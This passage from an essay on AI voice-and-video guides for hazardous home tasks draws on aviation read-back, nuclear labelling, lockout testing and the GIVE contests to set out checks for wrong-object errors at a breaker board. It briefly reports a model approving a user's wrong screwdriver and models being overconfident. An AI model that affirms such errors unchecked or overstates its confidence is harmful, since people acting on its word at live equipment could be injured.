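The wrong-tool examples from Kundu and colleagues are closer to near misses. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 said "Good" to a user with the wrong screwdriver. The model was watching a recording, so nobody acted on its reply, and the likely damage would have been a stripped screw. At a breaker board, the same reply could remove the last doubt of someone who had chosen the wrong switch.

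The risk is greater for people who can't check the guide's identifications by sight. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025) examines how six blind people and two with low vision used ChatGPT's live video and voice for everyday tasks, and which of its limitations got in their way. Most had already used AI services or remote help from sighted people.

If the assistant says the bottle on the left is the eye drops, a sighted person can read the label before using it. A blind person may tell two bottles apart by shape, weight or smell, but if these are the same, the assistant's word may be the only evidence. Asking the assistant again isn't an independent check, because it may misread the label in the same way. At the breaker board, a blind person could count the rows and switches by touch, but could not discover that two switches have the same printed label,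 "kitchen".

A study of eight people can reveal such problems but is too small to measure how common they are. Even if one user in ten encountered a dangerous wrong-object error, there would be a 43% chance that none of the eight did.

It may also be hard to tell afterwards that a wrong identification caused an injury. Someone who gets a shock after switching off the wrong breaker will seem to have been careless. Showing that "the kitchen switch" had two possible meanings would require a record of the guide's words and either a picture or a reliable account of which switch the person touched.

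## Checks and tests for steps that can hurt someone

In trades where using the wrong object can kill someone, workers back up a good description with other checks. They have the listener repeat the instruction, give every object its own label, or test the equipment before anyone touches it. Each check catches a different mistake, and a remote guide can borrow from all of them.

### Read-back in air traffic control

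When an air traffic controller gives a pilot a runway or a heading, the pilot repeats it and the controller listens for mistakes. Air traffic control records its radio traffic, so researchers have been able to measure how well this works.

A 1990s analysis for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, covered 48 hours of recordings from ten control towers. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) covered ten hours of talk between controllers and aircraft flying between airports.

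| Recordings | Instructions and messages | Wrong read-backs | Wrong read-backs the controller missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control towers, 1990s | 8,444 | 19 (0.2%) | 7 of 19 (37%) |
| Kansas City, 2016 | 1,169 | 9 (0.8%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |

Five of the 19 tower errors were mix-ups between left and right runways with the same number, similar to confusing two switches that are both marked "kitchen".

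Error rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006) found mistakes in about 6% of read-backs to approach and departure controllers, but only 1.3% when the scoring ignored some missing words and digits. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) reviews such studies and reports that controllers leave about 40% of wrong read-backs uncorrected. It also cites one study with a figure of 92%, and notes that the study's different method may explain the gap.

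Controllers and pilots miss errors partly because people hear what they expect to hear. In one exchange from the tower recordings, a controller told a pilot to change runway and land on "one six left". The pilot, who expected the other runway, read back "one six right". A controller can mishear the reply for the same reason, and may already be thinking about the next aircraft.

These figures cover only errors that someone said aloud. If a pilot reads back the correct runway and then lines up with the wrong one, the tape doesn't capture the error. Similarly, a follower can correctly repeat "the bottom kitchen switch" with a finger on the top one.

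Read-back also works badly when the message is long. Prinzo and colleagues found errors in 3.8% of read-backs when the controller's message covered one topic, such as a heading, and in 25.7% when it covered four. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009) later studied traffic between airports in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot*, and advised controllers to include no more than three topics in a message, and to repeat place names and spell them out if necessary. Three is too many for a novice at a breaker board, who should get one object at a time. But spelling helps with any part labelled with a code, since "B4" and "D4" sound alike on a poor line.

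An AI guide could automatically compare each read-back with its own instruction, as Chen and colleagues propose for control towers, but it would have to decide which differences matter. Pilots constantly reorder instructions and leave parts out, and controllers rightly accept most of these changes. A guide can make the comparison easier by choosing in advance one word that the person must repeat. For the breaker, that word is "bottom" or "lower". "Kitchen, bottom row" is therefore a good read-back, but "okay, the kitchen switch" isn't, because it leaves out the row.

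Aviation also has other defences. Chen and colleagues estimate very roughly that only one uncorrected read-back error in 163,000 leads to a runway incursion, in which an aircraft is on a runway without permission. Tower controllers can usually see the aircraft, and pilots can see the runway. Nobody is watching a follower on a voice call, so the guide can't assume that someone will later catch an error that gets past the read-back.

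### Confirmation, labels and locks

Nuclear plants use three-part communication, which adds a step to read-back. The sender gives the instruction, the receiver repeats it, and the sender confirms that the repetition is correct. A controller who hears a correct read-back can stay silent, but on a video call silence may mean that the connection has dropped. A remote guide should therefore say "That's correct, go ahead", and the follower should wait for those words. The live assistants in the *FLUID* comparison seldom spoke up at the right moment, which is another reason not to treat an AI guide's silence as approval.

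Many nuclear plant sites have two or more nearly identical reactors, called units, and each unit has duplicate sets of safety equipment, called trains. Because they look alike, workers sometimes shut down equipment in the wrong unit or train. Black (1987), in *Occurrence of Events Involving Wrong Unit / Wrong Train / Wrong Component*, added 28 such events to an earlier list of 220, for a total of 248 at US plants from 1981 to 1986. This count has no denominator, so it gives no error rate.

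*An Investigation of the Contributors to Wrong Unit or Wrong Train Events* (Persinko and Ramey-Smith, 1986) examined why workers at nuclear plants act on the wrong equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary of the study (NRC, 1987) lists inadequate labelling among the primary causes. Another NRC notice reviewed cases in which workers had accidentally disabled safety systems, and found that most began with someone misidentifying equipment. In some, nobody had properly verified the work. At the Turkey Point plant in Florida, an operator could get into the wrong unit because the same keys opened both, and different keys would have kept the operator out.

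Plants responded to many of the early events with larger labels and colour coding. At home, a person can do something similar by putting a piece of tape beside the lower kitchen switch, or by writing "sockets" there once a test has confirmed what the switch feeds.

To avoid confusion over whose left is meant, railways use names that don't depend on where anyone is standing. In Britain, the two tracks of a main line are called the "up" line and the "down" line, and each signal carries a plate with its own number. A driver who stops at a red signal and calls the signaller reads out that number, which the signaller can then check against the diagram. This is much safer than relying on a description such as "I'm at the signal by the bridge".

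In lockout, an electrician or maintenance worker switches off the supply, fits a personal padlock so that nobody can switch it back on, and keeps the key. The worker then tests the equipment itself, which is the most important step for identification. They first try the tester on a source known to be live, then on the equipment, then on the live source again. The last check shows whether the tester failed partway through, which would make a live wire look dead.

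The test works even if the guide named the wrong breaker, the follower misheard, or the electrician who wrote the label made a mistake. Suppose the follower switches off the wrong breaker in 2% of jobs and the test wrongly shows "dead" one time in 1,000. If the two faults are independent, the follower will open a live socket believing it is dead in about one job in 50,000.

### When a check is worth its cost

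Nobody could repair anything if every screw needed a read-back and a test. The grounding criterion already says that checking should rise with the stakes, and a simple rule puts numbers on it. Check if

*p* × *d* × *C* > *k*

where *p* is the chance that the follower has the wrong object, *d* is the share of those errors that the check would catch, *C* is the cost of an error and *k* is the cost of the check. The left side is the average loss that the check prevents.

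Suppose *p* is 0.02, *d* is 0.9 and the check takes 10 seconds. If picking up the wrong screwdriver would waste 60 seconds, the check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × 60, or about one second, so it isn't worth making. If the error would be as bad as losing 10,000 seconds, the check saves the equivalent of 180 seconds on average and is well worth making. The average saving equals the 10 seconds spent checking when an error is as bad as losing about 556 seconds, or a little over nine minutes.

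By the same rule, a poor check can be useless even when the stakes are high. If the guide asks "Have you got the right one?" and only one in 20 followers with the wrong switch notices, *d* is 0.05. With *C* at 10,000, the question saves 10 seconds on average, which is also how long it takes.

A second check has fewer errors left to catch, because *p* is about 0.002 after the first. If it catches 90% of those errors, as the first did, it saves 18 seconds and is still worth making. A third would save less than two seconds. But a second check that repeats the same question is unlikely to catch that many. If it catches only 30%, it saves six seconds and isn't worth making. The guide would do better to use a different kind of evidence, such as the test at the socket.

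*k* should include the time lost when a check raises a false alarm and, in an emergency such as a cardiac arrest, the harm done by delay.

#### Who decides what an error costs

The 10,000 seconds in the example is less than three hours, and hardly anyone would accept a serious electric shock to save three hours. If *C* were ten million seconds, about four months, the check would be worth making unless *p* was below roughly one in 900,000. No guide could show that it was that reliable. The exact value of *C* therefore doesn't matter for steps that can kill, and the guide should always check.

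Who is allowed to lower the value matters more. The company that builds the guide has a reason to set it too low, because frequent checks annoy customers and any shock would injure someone else. The follower may be in a hurry or not know how large the risk is, and other people in the house share that risk. A sensible arrangement is for people who know the trade to set a fixed minimum for dangerous steps, which the follower can raise but not lower. Under lockout, for example, a worker has to do the test even when they feel sure.

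The follower may also know of risks that the guide doesn't. Switching off the upper kitchen breaker by mistake could cut power to a fridge that holds insulin or a machine that helps someone breathe. Before anyone touches a switch, it is worth asking the follower, "Does anything on this board have to stay on?"

#### When nobody knows the chance of an error

A guide will rarely know *p*, but it can work out the value below which the check wastes time, which is *k* / (*d* × *C*). With *C* at 10,000, that is about one in 900. To skip the check, the guide needs good reason to believe that *p* is below this figure. Its own confidence isn't enough, given how overconfident the models were in Wang and Rambow's matching game.

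Past error rates for similar objects can help a guide decide whether to check. In the Map Task, the error rate was 0.2% for identical landmarks and 12% for duplicated ones. If an error wastes 1,000 seconds, a 10-second check that catches 90% of errors saves an average of about two seconds for identical landmarks and 108 for duplicated ones, before subtracting the time the check takes. A guide can therefore often make the right choice knowing only whether an object has a lookalike. If it doesn't know that, it should assume there is one until the follower has counted the similar objects.

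### A safe sequence for the breaker board

The steps below put these checks in order for the kitchen socket. The follower needs a two-pole voltage tester suitable for mains sockets, and should first try it on a socket known to be live.

| Step | What the guide says | What the guide needs before going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count the switches | "How many rows are there, and how many switches in each?" | Two rows of four |
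| 2. Read the labels aloud | "Read me every label, starting at the top left." | Eight labels, including both marked "kitchen" |
| 3. Find | "Look only at the bottom row. Put a finger below the kitchen switch, but don't move it yet." | "I've got it" |
| 4. Confirm | "What does the label directly above it say?" | "Lights", which matches the list from step 2 |
| 5. Switch off | "That's correct. Switch off the bottom kitchen switch and tape it down." | The follower reports the lever's position |
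| 6. Test the socket | "Test the socket, then try the tester on the live one again." | The socket is dead and the tester still works |
| 7. Touch | "Now undo the plate screws." | Before anyone touches the wires, a second test at the terminals |

The tape in step 5 stops someone from casually switching the power back on, though a breaker lock is better. Nobody should skip step 6. A lamp is a poor substitute for the tester because it stays dark even when the terminal is live if the bulb has failed or the neutral wire is broken. Step 7 includes a second test because the box behind a socket can contain wires from another circuit.

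If the socket is still live after step 5, the follower shouldn't flip other switches hoping to find the right one. The guide should go back to the list of labels and treat everything after that point as unconfirmed.

The follower can avoid most of the identification problem by turning off the main switch, which cuts the power to every circuit on the board and usually has no lookalike. The follower then doesn't have to choose between two kitchen switches. The whole house loses power, perhaps including the light over the board and the router that carries the call, so the guide has to give the remaining steps beforehand. The cables that feed the main switch stay live. The test is still necessary, because solar panels or a second board may still supply the socket.

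### When to stop and send for someone

In some places the law allows only a licensed electrician to replace a socket, and a guide should find this out before step 1. Elsewhere, it should end the job and tell the follower to call an electrician if

- the socket still tests live with both kitchen switches off
- the follower has no suitable tester, or two tests disagree
- the follower's answers don't match the list of labels after two attempts
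- there are scorch marks, damp, damaged insulation or more wires than the guide expected
- the next step involves the main supply cable or anything behind the board's inner cover.

The developer should write such conditions down before the guide goes into use, because in the middle of a job the follower wants to finish, the guide has already explained half of it, and each new oddity seems small. The guide also has to make sure things are safe when the job stops. If the follower is holding a loose socket, for example, telling them to consult a professional is not enough. The guide should also have them leave the breaker off, keep everyone away from exposed wires and, if it can be done safely, put the cover back.

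### Testing a guide on people

A contest called GIVE, short for Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments, tested computer-generated instructions on people among lookalike objects more than 15 years ago.

*Report on the First NLG Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments* (Byron, Koller and colleagues, 2009) describes a test in which volunteers downloaded a treasure-hunt game set in a 3D building. For each game, software randomly picked one of the competing guide programs and one of three buildings. The guide program had a complete map and sent written instructions as the player moved. To win, the player had to press certain buttons in the right order, which opened a safe with a trophy inside. The other buttons did nothing or set off an alarm.

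One building in the first round was a single room full of buttons, many of which no simple description could tell apart, so a program might have to ask for the blue button to the left of another blue button. *Report on the Second NLG Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments*, by Koller, Striegnitz and colleagues, describes the second round, which added a grid of buttons and two rows of buttons in booths, where the player couldn't see them all at once. Players could also move freely instead of in fixed steps, so an instruction like "move three steps forward" no longer worked. The third round kept the same task, and Striegnitz, Denis and colleagues also counted wrong button presses (*Report on the Second Second Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments*, 2011).

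| Round | Guide programs | Games | Games won, worst to best program | Wrong presses as a share of all actions, best to worst program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 5 | 1,143 | 18% to 73% | Not reported |
| 2010 | 7 | 1,825 | 3% to 47% | Not reported |
| 2011 | 8 | 536 | 32% to 70% | 9% to 49% |

The program at 18% was deliberately bad. It told players only whether they were getting "warmer" or "colder", and the organisers included it to see whether the contest results would distinguish a poor guide from a good one. Any test of a guide would benefit from a similar control.

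Counting wrong presses revealed problems that the other measures didn't. Players who won with the most accurate program of 2011 took about 14 actions, so at an error rate of 9% they pressed roughly one wrong button per game. This rarely mattered in the game, but switching one wrong breaker per job would be unacceptable. Players' opinions were a poor guide to accuracy. When they rated how easily they could identify the buttons, on a scale from −100 to 100, two of the programs scored 39 and 37, but players pressed wrong buttons 9% of the time with the first and 21% with the second.

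Koller, Striegnitz and colleagues found in *Validating the web-based evaluation of NLG systems* that the contest's results were consistent with a laboratory experiment, so running it over the internet seems to have done little harm. The programs are long obsolete, and their scores don't measure how well current AI models would do. Every program knew where all the buttons were, which made its job easier than a remote guide's, but the job was also harder because players couldn't reply, so no program could ask for a read-back.

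A test for today's AI guides could use a real breaker board with no mains power and a small lamp to show what each switch controls. Some boards would have two switches with the same label, and in some trials the camera would show only one row of switches. The guide would instruct ordinary people who didn't know what the test was for. The main result would be the number of times someone moved the wrong switch.

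The testers would also need to count finished jobs and unnecessary questions, because a guide that refused every job would never cause a wrong action. They could use boards without duplicates to measure how often the guide asks questions it doesn't need to.

### How many trials are enough

If a guide completes a set of independent trials with no wrong-object acts, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of such acts is roughly three divided by the number of trials. After 300 trials with none, the true rate could still be about 1%, since a guide with a 1% rate would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, chance of that result.

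| Trials with no wrong-object act | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 100,000 people used the guide on boards like those in the test, a 1% error rate would mean 1,000 wrong switches. One wrong act in the 300 trials would raise the highest plausible rate to about 1.6%.

The trials also have to be independent. If 30 people each do ten trials on the same board, someone who misunderstands "bottom row" may repeat the mistake in all ten, and someone who has learned where the switch is will keep getting it right. These 300 trials provide less evidence about the error rate than one trial each with 300 people. The measured error rate applies only to conditions like those in the test. If the rate is 1% on boards with duplicate labels and negligible on others, and one real board in ten has duplicates, the overall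 rate is about 0.1%.

Testers can learn more from fewer trials by asking some followers to put a finger on the wrong switch on purpose and seeing whether the guide notices. If it catches 90 of 100 planted errors, *d*, the true share it catches, is probably between 83% and 94%. Testers can estimate *p*, the rate at which followers choose wrongly, from ordinary trials. With *p* at 2% and *d* at 90%, about 0.2% of trials would end in a wrong act. Ruling out a higher rate directly would take some 1,500 trials without a wrong act. Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, though, because a person who is pretending may hesitate or hold the finger in clear view of the camera, while someone who has honestly picked the wrong switch will answer quickly and sound sure.
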